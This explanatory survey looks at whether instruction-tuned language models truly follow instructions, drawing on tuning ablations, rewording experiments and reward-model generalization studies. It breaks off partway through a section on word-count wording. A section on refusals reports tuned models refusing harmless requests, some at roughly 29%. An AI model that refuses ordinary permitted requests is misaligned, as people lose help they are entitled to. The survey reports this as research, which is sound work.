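# Do instruction-tuned language models truly follow instructions? The evidence from rare and unusual requests

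## What it means for a model to follow an instruction

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a person asks in ordinary language. Chatbots and coding assistants depend on it because people steer them almost entirely through written requests. The models behind these products usually do what people ask, but most requests resemble those in the models' training data, so a good response may come from a learned habit that happens to suit the request. Researchers therefore study rare and unusual requests, where the habit would produce a different response from the one requested.

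### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program generates text by picking a likely token, appending it and running the model again. In pretraining, developers adjust the network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. This procedure does not mark requests as something to carry out. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a model might continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". That continuation is a reasonable guess about the next line of a web page.

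Instruction tuning is further training of a pretrained model on requests paired with suitable responses, so that it answers requests instead of merely continuing text. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) did this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* by rewriting 62 existing datasets as written instructions and tuning a model with 137 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) on the mixture. The tuning minimises the average of −log p(response | instruction) over the training pairs. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the loss includes only the response tokens.

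Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI applied to GPT-3. OpenAI first used example responses written by contractors for ordinary instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The term "instruction-tuned model" commonly covers models with or without the reinforcement learning stage.

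### The Turking Test

Before instruction tuning became common, Efrat and Levy (2020) tested in *The Turking Test* whether a model with pretraining alone could follow written instructions. The name refers to "turkers", people who do small online jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk by reading guidelines. Efrat and Levy gave GPT-2, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, tasks of decreasing difficulty, from the turkers' own work, such as writing questions about a paragraph, to writing the nth word of a sentence.

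GPT-2 failed at nearly everything. It wrote the correct word 2.0% of the time, less than the 6.4% it would have scored by always answering "the". It correctly listed all the nouns in a sentence 9% of the time, and 3.5% of the time when the instruction added a condition, such as nouns that start with a vowel. Its scores were this low even though Efrat and Levy graded leniently, accepting valid answers followed by irrelevant text and reporting only the better result from two ways of generating output.

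The errors are more informative than the scores. GPT-2 often treated its prompt as an unfinished document, adding more news highlights when instructed to write questions about them. When asked for the nth word of a sentence, it repeated the sentence or the instruction in 46% of its outputs. One set of guidelines prohibited questions with "why" and some with "how", but 49% of the outputs contained a prohibited question.

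Three years later, Efrat and Levy worked with Zhou, Liu and colleagues on *LIMA* (2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, and the crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time. The paper described this as "essentially passing the Turking Test" for that task. Judging responses is a different task from picking out the nth word, so the two results can't be compared directly. Still, models that mostly continued their prompts had given way to models that mostly answered them, and researchers disagree about what caused the change.

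### Agreement and dependence

Suppose a prompt contains a gloomy film review and the instruction "Classify the sentiment of this text", and the model outputs "negative". The output agrees with the instruction but may not depend on it. A model that had seen thousands of labelled reviews might output "negative" after any gloomy review, whatever the instruction said, because the input alone can reveal the task. In one experiment, *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) removes the instruction from multiple-choice questions to test whether models can infer the task without it.

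One way to test whether a model follows instructions is to keep the input fixed, change the instruction, and check whether the response changes as it should. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) ran this test on five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of instruction-tuned models. In one task, the model should return the answer to an arithmetic word problem under the usual instruction and twice the answer under the changed one. If the answer is 12, a model that returns 12 both times has solved the problem but has not followed the changed instruction.

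A count of instruction-following failures has to leave out problems that the model cannot solve in the first place. Farajidizaji and Raina's Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR) therefore covers only items that a model solves under the usual instruction. It is the share of those items on which the model still gives the usual answer when told to give another. On a set of 180 problems called MultiArith, their smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, returned the original answer only 14.8% of the time when told to double it, which looks like good compliance. But it solved only 8.7% of the problems under the usual instruction, and on those its IFFR was 60.7%. That is about sixteen problems, and the rate varied widely with the wording of the prompt, so the exact figure is not very reliable. The 9-billion-parameter model solved 78.3% of the same problems and had an IFFR of 5.2%.

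*mFollowIR* (2025) applies the same design to document search. It keeps the query the same but adds a condition to the accompanying instruction, so that fewer documents count as relevant. A search system that uses the instruction should rank the excluded documents lower than before.

A model that follows instructions should change its response when the meaning of the instruction changes and keep it when only the phrasing does. Efrat and Levy gave GPT-2 two almost identical instructions, one to return the nth word of a sentence and the other to return the nth character. In a sample of its repetitive outputs, 96% of those for the nth character began with the sentence itself, while none of those for the nth word did. So GPT-2 was sensitive to the wording without following either instruction.

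### Four explanations of apparent success

At least four accounts could explain why an instruction-tuned model does well on most requests, and they lead to different expectations about requests unlike those in its training.

One account is that instruction tuning teaches a general ability to follow instructions, which carries over to new tasks. If this is right, models should have little trouble with a clear but unfamiliar instruction. Wei and colleagues tested for transfer by sorting their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, leaving one cluster out of the tuning, and testing on it. The tuned model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt. A model tuned on the same inputs and outputs without the written instructions did substantially worse on new task types, so practice on many tasks does not explain the whole gain. Ouyang and colleagues also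 found that their models could summarise code and answer questions about it, though such requests were very rare in the tuning data. This is good evidence for transfer, but it has two limits. Wei and colleagues saw the benefit only in their two largest models, and tuning made models of 8 billion parameters and below worse on new tasks. The code examples come from informal probing, and similar text may have been common in pretraining even though the requests were rare in tuning.

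Instruction tuning may mostly teach a model what answers look like. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, reduced the task definitions in a tuning set to a list of permitted outputs, or removed them entirely, and the resulting models did almost as well as models tuned on the full definitions. They also found that a lightly tuned model scored 43%, while random guessing among the permitted labels scored 42.6%. The Atomic Instruction Gap study also supports this view, since changing only the style of the labels on answer options lowered scores, even though a label's style has no bearing on which option is correct. Kung and Peng tested models of at most 7 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that some understanding of instructions may already exist before tuning, which their experiments could not detect. If tuning mostly teaches format, models should do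 worse when a request keeps its meaning but takes an unfamiliar form.

One view is that models can already follow instructions after pretraining. Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later tuning teaches it which style or format to use with people. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and judged that 88% of its responses met the requirements of the prompt. Of the 50 test prompts, 43 had a training example in a related format. On 20 prompts without one, 80% of responses met the requirements. Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on responses without the instructions. These models won about 43% of comparisons against ordinary instruction-tuned models, where 50% would mean equal quality. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language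 Models* (2024) reports a similar result.

Hewitt and colleagues also found that Llama-2-7B, before instruction tuning, gave a higher probability to the right response for an instruction than to the response for a random other instruction 80.4% of the time. After tuning, the figure was 77.4%. This comparison is easy because a model could rank the two responses correctly by topic alone. It could match a text about tiramisu to a request about tiramisu without recognizing what the user asked it to do.

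Critics replied that on many tasks performance keeps improving with much more tuning than the superficial alignment hypothesis seems to allow. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) respond in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by measuring the length of the shortest program that, given access to a model, reaches a chosen score. One of their benchmarks was IFEval, which tests whether outputs meet requirements that simple code can check, such as a word count. With the pretrained model Olmo3-7B, reaching 68.5% took an adaptation program of about three megabytes. After Olmo3's later training stages, making the program longer than about a kilobyte improved the score little. So the pretrained model could already be adapted to reach that score, and later training greatly shortened the program needed. However, the later stages included training data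 for IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain some of the effect.

A model may have learned to keep to a word limit, avoid bullet points and answer in French as separate skills, with no common ability behind them. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on eight types of unconventional instruction, provides some evidence for this. Claude 4 Opus, in its reasoning mode, scored 90% on English prompts that asked for deliberately wrong answers and 47% on those that ruled out conventional formatting. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 33% and 72%. If the models differed only in how much they had of one ability, the better model should lead on both types. Each model leads on the same type in the Chinese version too. But two models with an equally general ability would also produce this pattern of scores if one had a strong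 habit of giving correct answers and the other of writing tidy lists.

These accounts are partly compatible. The pretraining account explains where the ability comes from, which fits any view of what the ability is. A model could also have a fairly general ability that a strong habit overrides on particular requests. The answer may well depend on model size, given the results of Wei and colleagues and those of Farajidizaji and Raina.

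### Long-tailed instructions and three reasons for failure

A long-tailed instruction is one that a person would find clear but that is of a kind rare or absent in training data. The name describes how requests are distributed, with a few kinds making up most of what people ask and many others appearing rarely. Even among the ten broad categories Ouyang and colleagues used, open-ended writing made up 45.6% of prompts and extracting information from a text made up 1.9%. Few developers publish their tuning data, so outsiders usually have to infer that an instruction is rare. Zhang and colleagues examined widely used tuning datasets, listed the conventions that the responses followed, and wrote instructions that reverse them.

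A model may fail to follow a rare instruction because it has had little training on similar ones, rather than because a particular learned habit interferes. An instruction to reply with the third word of the question, in capitals, is probably of this kind.

An instruction may also conflict with a model's prior, which is the response it tends to give from training regardless of the instruction. To follow a prior-conflicting instruction correctly, the model must give a different response from the one its prior favours. One prompt in Inverse IFEval asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without separate paragraphs or a list. Each sentence of the answer is easy to write, but models have learned to set out advice as a list.

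A model may also fail because the task is too hard. If it cannot solve a word problem, it cannot return twice the answer, and its failure is not evidence of how it handled the word "twice". A test of instruction following therefore has to establish task competence first, meaning the ability to solve the underlying task when asked in the usual way.

Rarity and conflict often occur together, but not always. Requests for code without comments are not unusual, but they conflict with tuning data full of well-commented code. Conversely, a classification task can use labels that are unfamiliar but not misleading. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) compares such neutral labels with natural and reversed ones. More examples may well fix a failure caused by rarity, but more conventional tuning could worsen a failure caused by conflict, because it could strengthen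 the prior behind it. The two causes are hard to tell apart afterwards. GPT-2 scored 2% on the nth-word task, but Efrat and Levy had no easier version to show that it could find the nth word at all, so the score could reflect a lack of competence as much as a failure to follow the instruction.

### What a good probe needs

A test of whether a model follows instructions needs a clear instruction, a task the model can do, and a requested response that differs from the one the model would usually give.

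Writing clear instructions takes more work than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues had reviewers from product, engineering and operations teams check each of their initial questions alongside the experts, and kept only those that every reviewer approved. Some clear instructions may also conflict with a model's training. For example, a model trained for honesty may refuse to make a false statement, which is different from overlooking the instruction.

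Researchers can keep task difficulty from affecting the result by choosing very easy tasks or by measuring competence separately. *Absurd World* (2026) uses easy tasks, which are small and fully specified but have rules that contradict what a model has learned to expect. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) measures competence separately by scoring each response twice, once for being correct and once for being the right kind of answer. For example, a model that names Lyon as the capital of France is incorrect, but it has understood that the instruction asks for a city.

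A probe can test whether a model follows an instruction only if the model's habitual response differs from the requested one. Otherwise, a correct output could come from either habit or the instruction. Asking for double the answer works well because the usual and requested answers are both single numbers, and they differ unless the answer is zero. But requiring a different habitual response selects for instructions that conflict with the model's habits, so a low score is evidence about how the model handles conflict and only indirectly about how it handles rare instructions. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their instructions are useful in themselves, and compare them to IQ test items, which few people meet in daily life. The scoring method can also create or conceal failures, particularly on multiple-choice questions.

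### How an average hides the tail

Invented figures show why ordinary scores give so little warning. Suppose that 95% of the requests a model receives are common and it follows 98% of them, while the other 5% are rare and it follows 20% of them. The overall score is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.931 + 0.010 = 0.941,

or 94.1%. If the model failed every rare request the score would be 93.1%, and if it followed every one, 98.1%. The whole range from complete failure to complete success on the tail moves the average by five points. Yet the rare requests produce 4.0 of the 5.9 percentage points of failure, about two thirds of the total. A developer who raised performance on common requests from 98% to 99% would gain nearly as much overall as one who doubled the success rate on rare ones.

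Whether that matters depends on the use. For someone who wants a recipe, 94.1% is probably fine. *problems with instruction following as an alignment target*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, says that current models rarely disobey instructions but suggests that even one failure in a thousand is far too many for safety. It adds that a system with checks on its own work might tolerate more failures.

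Benchmarks that sample requests in proportion to their frequency also contain few rare ones. If 5% of IFEval's 541 prompts were rare, there would be 27 of them, and the difference between following 20% and 40% of those would be only five or six responses.

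## Experiments that alter the training data

If instruction tuning teaches a model to use instructions, removing or corrupting them in the tuning data should make the model much worse at following instructions. Several groups have tried this since 2023, and the declines were mostly small. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these results.

### Task definitions without the meaning

Kung and Peng used Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 of the tasks and tested it on 119 others.

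One definition in the collection describes a short story with two possible middles and asks for the number, 1 or 2, of the middle that makes the story incoherent. Kung and Peng simplified this definition to "Label: 1. Label: 2.", which lists the permitted outputs but doesn't explain how to choose between them. Tasks with free-text answers have no labels to list, so they deleted those definitions.

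Models trained with simplified definitions scored almost as well as models trained with full definitions, whether they saw 10 training items per task or 800. On a measure that gives credit for overlapping words, full definitions had a small advantage on classification tasks. Part of that advantage came from a task whose full definition repeats the label "REFERENCE" eight times. That label was correct for 94% of the items. The model with the full definition used it 55% of the time and the model with the simplified definition 4%, but neither ever produced an exactly correct answer for that class.

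In a second experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions and gave each task a worked example with the right form but the wrong answer. If the analogy was "soda : can, water : bottle", the wrong example might replace "bottle" with an unsuitable container. With up to 50 training items per task, models tuned on wrong examples did almost as well as models tuned on right ones. With 200 items, models tuned on right examples did slightly better. But wrong examples in the test prompt lowered every model's score, most of all on analogy tasks. The models were therefore using the examples in the prompt, which makes it unlikely that they had learned only what an output should look like.

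The near-equal results may also be due to the worked examples in the prompt. Hewitt and colleagues point out that Kung and Peng cut down the definitions but left the examples in place. A model with a simplified definition still saw two correct examples and could have inferred the task from them. The experiment shows that full definitions added little to labels and examples, but not that a model would ignore a definition if that were all it had.

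The comparison with random guessing is harder to dismiss. It uses exact-match scoring, which counts a response as correct only if it is identical to the expected answer. Before tuning, T5 produced a permitted label 27% of the time and scored 12.8% on the classification tasks. After tuning on a single item per task, it produced a permitted label 97% of the time and scored 43%, about the same as random guessing among the labels. Learning to output a label could therefore account for nearly all of the 30-point gain. With 200 items per task, the score reached 52%, a little better than guessing.

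Poor formatting can also hide ability. T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34.0% on the same tasks, below random guessing, because only 65% of its outputs were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng allowed it to output only permitted labels, it scored 51.3%.

They repeated the main experiment on LLaMA-7B, a larger model, and its score fell by about three points with simplified definitions. They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already tuned on a broad set of requests, which they did not tune further. On free-text tasks, it scored 44.4 with full definitions and 34.8 with simplified ones. Alpaca relied on the definitions, so the T5 result does not hold for instruction-tuned models in general.

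### Scrambled instructions in newer models

The closest recent counterpart is *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), in which Alajrami, Tan and Aletras tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 examples. The share of instructions they damaged ranged from none to all. The damage included deleting, shuffling, replacing and misspelling words, usually a quarter of those in an instruction.

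Damaging the instructions used for tuning made almost no difference to benchmark scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.1% after tuning on clean instructions and 78.6% after tuning on damaged ones. In a separate run, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 56.0% on school mathematics after tuning on clean instructions and 58.0% after tuning on completely shuffled ones, a difference within the noise.

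These benchmarks, however, are a poor test of what the models learned from instructions. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.3% on MMLU before any tuning, after clean tuning and after fully damaged tuning. If tuning doesn't change a score, we shouldn't expect damaged tuning data to change it either. Alajrami and colleagues also report a few answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, tuned entirely on damaged instructions. It handled misspellings in a question about adjective order but answered wrongly when "following" replaced "correct". That suggests it still depended on the important words, but four answers to one type of question are weak evidence.

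Nobody seems to have repeated Kung and Peng's own design, with label-only definitions and a random-guessing baseline, on a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues used a method called response tuning, which keeps the ordinary tuning loss but replaces each instruction with an empty string. The model is trained on about a thousand good responses without the requests they answer. At test time, it receives requests as usual.

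The win rate was 43.3% for Llama-2-7B and 43.7% for OLMo-7B. Without any tuning, the two models won 2.4% and 4.7% of comparisons against their ordinary instruction-tuned versions.

Hewitt and colleagues checked several ways the requests could have leaked into training. Some responses begin by restating the question, so the researchers had GPT-4 find and rewrite the 99 that did. OLMo's win rate was then 43.3%, though it varied more between training runs. The markers around each turn contain the words "user" and "assistant", which might hint at what to do. When the researchers replaced these words with meaningless letters, Llama's win rate was 41.8%. Developers also increasingly include instruction-tuning data in pretraining, which would make the result less surprising. OLMo's developers say they did not do this intentionally, and OLMo gave the same result.

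*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* extends the finding to four newer models from the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral families. Three student evaluators rated responses to 805 requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, they judged 97% of responses acceptable after response tuning on one dataset and 99% after ordinary tuning, compared with 5% before any tuning. The gap was wider on a second dataset, with 87% acceptable after response tuning and 96% after ordinary tuning. The study suggests that models learn how responses relate to requests from sources such as question-and-answer forums, which are common in pretraining data.

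The researchers even tuned Llama on 1,000 news passages that were not written as responses to requests, and it still responded suitably to a range of requests. However, GPT-4o had first rewritten the passages in the voice of a friendly assistant.

### Poems, chess games and three rules

Response tuning still shows the model what good answers look like. To test whether this is necessary, Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on a single narrow task and tested them on general requests. They tuned one model, a Llama-2-7B, on only 571 poems, each paired with a request to write a poem with that title. In the paper's results table, this model has a win rate of 22.9% against the ordinary instruction-tuned model, compared with 2.4% for the untuned model. The paper's introduction gives the poetry figure as 23.7%, which is the table's figure for school mathematics and was probably taken from the wrong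 row.

Tuning on Python snippets gave 16.9%, and tuning on recipes gave 14.6%. Tuning on chess games gave only 2.1%, because the model answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the model learned to begin every response with a chess opening because openings are so predictable.

The mathematics-tuned model used its training format on requests that resembled its training problems. On most others it wrote a fairly normal answer, followed by the four hash signs and number that end every solution in the training set. This is good evidence that models can handle kinds of request absent from their tuning data. But, as Hewitt and colleagues note, recipe requests are common in the pretraining data even though they are absent from a tuning set of poems. The experiment therefore can't show how a model would handle an instruction that is rare in both the tuning and pretraining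 data.

Finally, they did without training and combined the pretrained model with three handwritten rules. For each possible next token w after the text x, the combined probability is

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules give each token a score, and a score of s multiplies the token's relative probability by e^s.

- The token that ends the response gains 15/250 for every token already written, so long responses become steadily less likely.
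- Fifteen tokens get a fixed change. "I" loses 5, for example, which makes it about 150 times less likely, because the untuned model tended to use it to begin mistaken refusals.
- Every token already used in the response loses 1.5, which cuts its relative probability to about 22% and discourages repetition.

Llama-2-7B with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons. Without the first rule it won 10.4%, without the second 16.3% and without the third 14.3%. None of the rules encodes what a particular request asks for, so the connection between request and response must come from the pretrained model. The answers were still often weak. Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the three printed in the paper, an explanation of kickball, really good. They tested the rules only on Llama-2-7B, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with the rules or the single-task tuning on newer models.

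### Refusing without having seen the requests

A model may need little more than the topic of an ordinary question to answer it sensibly. Refusals are a better test because the model has to treat some requests differently from others. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* describes adding up to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary training responses, without the unsafe requests that had prompted the refusals. The researchers then measured how often the tuned models refused unsafe requests and harmless requests with similar wording.

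The table gives the results for responses from the LIMA dataset. "Paired" models also saw the requests during tuning.

| Model | Unsafe requests refused: responses only, no refusals added | Responses only, 500 refusals | Paired, 500 refusals | Harmless requests refused: responses only / paired, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 24% | 72% | 80% | 20% / 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 85% | 77% | 29% / 13% |
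| Mistral-7B | 24% | 41% | 69% | 4% / 9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24% | 35% | 69% | 18% / 14% |

Gemma-2-9B learned to refuse mainly unsafe requests when trained on refusals alone. Llama trained this way refused even more unsafe requests than Llama trained on requests paired with refusals, but it also refused more than twice as many harmless ones. The other two models learned much less without the requests. The results are rather unstable, since Mistral did better with 100 refusals (60%) than with 500.

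Many of the refusals gave a reason, such as that the request involved a crime or cruelty to animals, so a model could learn from them which topics to avoid. It still had to recognize those topics in a new request and connect them with refusal, and nothing in the tuning data showed it how to do that.

### Why the two lines seem to clash

Kung and Peng found that tuning works nearly as well with most of the instruction missing, and Hewitt and colleagues found much the same. Kung and Peng conclude that the gains from tuning may come from superficial patterns such as the output format, while Hewitt and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already connect instructions with responses. The tuning experiments alone can't distinguish these explanations, because removing the instructions could make little difference either if the model never learned to use them or if it could use them already.

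The models and tests also differed. Kung and Peng's main model was small and classified no better than chance after light tuning, so there was little sign that it had a hidden ability for tuning to reveal. The 7-billion-parameter models could answer everyday requests once something pushed them toward answering. Model size may matter, though the two Gemma models in the response-tuning study differed only modestly on ordinary requests, with 84% and 90% of responses acceptable.

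The claim that tuning mostly teaches the form of a response is compatible with the claim that pretraining connects common requests to their answers. By 2026 researchers were citing both lines of work in support of a single view. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, lists Kung and Peng among the evidence that tuning mainly brings out capabilities from pretraining. That conclusion goes beyond what Kung and Peng showed, because their experiments could not detect such capabilities.

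The program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure give a more exact way to combine the claims. If C(T_δ) is the shortest length that reaches score δ on task T without a model, and C(T_δ | θ) the shortest with access to a model's weights θ, the information the model contains about the task is

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

A pretrained model can contain most of the information a task requires and still need a long program to extract it, so tuning can contribute substantially without supplying the underlying ability. No one can compute the shortest such program, so the measurements give only upper limits on its length.

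The stronger claim that tuned models ignore instructions doesn't fit the evidence. Alpaca lost almost ten points without full definitions, and Gemma-2-9B refused unsafe requests far more often than harmless ones. Developers also now train models on verifiable constraints, such as the word counts in IFEval, so results from 2023 may understate what current tuning teaches.

### What a win rate leaves out

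Much of the evidence for response tuning comes from win rates judged by GPT-4. A win rate compares two models but does not measure how many instructions either followed. Two models could split the wins 43 to 57 because the judge preferred one's style, whether both followed every instruction or both often failed.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* reports human comparisons of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B tuned on the Alpaca data. Evaluators preferred the response-tuned model 4% of the time and the ordinary one 16% of the time, and called the other 80% ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the response-tuned model a win rate of 44%. GPT-4, which had to pick a winner, chose it 39% of the time. So a win rate near 43% can mean that people usually saw no difference in helpfulness.

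Changing only the style of the training responses can also raise a model's win rate. The same researchers used a language model to rewrite the responses for clarity, structure and tone. On two of the three datasets, models tuned on the rewritten responses won substantially more comparisons than models tuned on the originals, although the rewriting added no information about which response belongs to which request.

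The test requests are mostly everyday ones, such as advice on passwords or a trip to Japan, for which the model's prior is usually a suitable answer. A high win rate on them therefore doesn't show what the model would do if an instruction required a different answer.

### Does a judgement of instruction following carry over?

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) included instructions of that kind in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, a testbed for reward models. They wanted to know whether a model trained to score responses that people can check would also score accurately the responses that people can't. They replaced the final layer of LLaMA-30B with one that outputs a score, and tuned the model to score the better of two responses to an instruction higher, based on how well each followed it. They then tested the model on a different kind of instruction, where random guessing would be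 right half the time. They built 69 such pairings of training and test data.

Tuning generalized well between ordinary subjects. A model tuned on Python problems chose the better response to US history questions 84% of the time. Tuning generalized badly to instructions that asked for something a helpful assistant would not normally do. A model tuned on US history chose correctly on only 12.4% of requests for unhelpful answers, and chose the helpful response on the rest. A model tuned on Python chose correctly on 42.4% of requests for wrong answers to science questions. Models tuned directly on those two kinds of request scored 100% and 95.2%, so the distinction was not too hard to learn.

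Clymer and colleagues compared the reward models with a simple rule that picks the response that is more predictable according to the original language model. Across all the test data, the reward models agreed with this rule 70% of the time and with the correct answer 66% of the time. If the reward models had learned to use predictability as a shortcut during tuning, they should have relied on it more after training on data where it worked well. That relationship was weak, and it remains unclear why the reward models agreed with the rule so often.

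Clymer and colleagues found that larger models judged better across ordinary subjects but did not improve on average on the tests designed to expose such errors. A little relevant data often helped much more. For most of the pairings they examined this way, replacing six of about 650 training examples with examples from the test distribution completely changed the result. One exception was a preference for short responses, which persisted even when 10% of the training examples contradicted it. They also tried methods that read the model's internal activations, but the best of these did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on 6 of the 15 hardest pairings.

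These results fit the view that a pretrained model may be able to tell whether a response follows an instruction, while ordinary tuning rewards it for something easier, such as preferring helpful answers. But Clymer and colleagues tested models that score responses, and they caution that models that write responses may generalize differently. Their largest model dates from 2023, and no one appears to have run the full testbed on newer models of either kind.

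## Experiments that reword or replace the instruction

Researchers can also change the instruction without retraining the model. They word the instruction in several ways, keep the task, input and correct answer fixed, and compare the scores. The usual measures are the standard deviation of the scores and the gap between the best and worst wording. If the model follows instructions, paraphrases should barely change its score, while an instruction for a different task should lower its score on the original one.

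### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage implies another. Some templates asked the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that...?" Others asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. Still others put an unrelated remark about boiling bonito flakes between the two passages, or added no words at all.

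Most of the models received between 4 and 256 solved examples, either as tuning data or in the prompt. All of them, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, learned as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. They generally did much worse with neither.

T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, could do the task without solved examples. It scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a prompt that asked whether the text was grammatically correct. All the passages were grammatical, so a model that answered the question about grammar would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. But T0++ did not ignore its instructions completely, since it was the only model that, without examples, did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind.

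The required answer words affected the models' learning more than the question did. Webson and Pavlick found that a smaller T0 learned the inference task much faster when the prompt asked whether the paragraph started with "the" and kept "yes" and "no" as answers than when it asked the right question but required "cat" and "dog".

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) checked this with crowd workers. The researchers tested each worker on the first item they saw, so nobody could learn the task from earlier ones. For the misleading instructions, they chose passages where the inference task and the stated task had opposite answers, so a single "yes" or "no" showed which task the person or model had done.

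People given an irrelevant remark usually did the inference task anyway. With one remark about Middle English, people scored 79%, GPT-4 scored 75% and T0++ scored 83%. The 2021 result for irrelevant instructions therefore doesn't show a difference between models and people, but the result for misleading instructions does. When asked whether two passages had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored 0 on inference, while T0++ and GPT-4 did the inference task on all five items. Across all the misleading instructions, however, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, with a lot of variation between instructions.

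### Familiar and unfamiliar phrasings

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested smaller changes in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*. They tuned T5 models on Super-NaturalInstructions and then damaged or rewrote the definitions of new tasks. On questions about whether a text contains an answer, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.8% with the original definition, 20.1% with its words shuffled, and 2.4% with the definition of a random other task. Adding two correct examples to the prompt raised these scores to 63.6%, 59.4% and 53.3%. The model therefore did better with a wrong definition and two examples than with the right definition alone, though this held for only three of the six task types that Gu and colleagues scored by exact match. Examples in the prompt can hide most of a model's sensitivity to the instruction.

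The most detailed early study of ordinary rewording is *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023). It collected 319 instructions from 36 graduate students in language processing, who wrote what they would naturally type for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, a mixed set of language tasks. Sun and colleagues compared these unseen instructions with instructions from the models' tuning data. They took the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's response, so a badly formatted reply could not lower the score.

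Unseen phrasings lowered the average scores of all five main models by 2.2 to 5.6 points. The paper's introduction gives a drop of 6.9 points for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, a T5 model tuned on a large instruction collection, but the results table gives 2.2. Scores also varied more with unseen phrasings. On BIG-bench question answering, the standard deviation of this Flan-T5 model's scores across wordings was 1.8 points for instructions it had seen and 8.5 for those it had not.

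Three drops were larger than 10 points: 11.4 for T0++ on yes-or-no tasks, and 15.7 and 14.0 for two sizes of Alpaca on tasks with several categories. Each comes almost entirely from one dataset. T0++ fell from 99.6% to 60.9% on the Winowhy dataset and changed by less than eight points on each of the other three. Both Alpaca models fell by more than 30 points on one dataset and improved slightly on the other. These drops therefore don't show that rewording usually lowers scores by 10 points. The 99.6% score may also mean that T0++ had trained on Winowhy or something very similar, in which case the familiar instruction could have cued memorised answers.

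On MMLU, rewording made little difference, and T0++ gained 0.2 points. Sun and colleagues think this is because the students' instructions for multiple-choice questions resembled those in the tuning data. If so, the models handled new wording well only when it was similar to wording they had been tuned on.

Sun and colleagues also gave the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 instructions from its tuning data that were for the wrong task but required the same form of output as the right one. On seven datasets, it averaged 57.4% with these instructions, 56.8% with the students' suitable but unseen ones, and 56.4% with the task designers' instructions. The safer conclusion is that the wrong instructions did no worse. Sun and colleagues present them as better, but the difference is smaller than the variation between wordings, which was about two points. Even the safer conclusion is surprising, and it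 fits the view that tuning teaches a model to recognise a format.

The same experiment also provides evidence against the idea that the model looked only at format. When Sun and colleagues negated the most suitable familiar instruction, the average score fell from 60.5% to 30.0%. The score fell from 78.0% to 11.2% on one dataset and hardly changed on two others, so the model responded to the negation on some tasks but not on others.

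### Ten ways to ask for a word count

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applied this kind of test to current models. The researchers wrote 100 short requests and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models from seven providers answered each request three times per wording, and a program counted the words. The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose saved replies almost never reached 8 words under any wording. The researchers could not rule out a fault in how they had extracted those replies.

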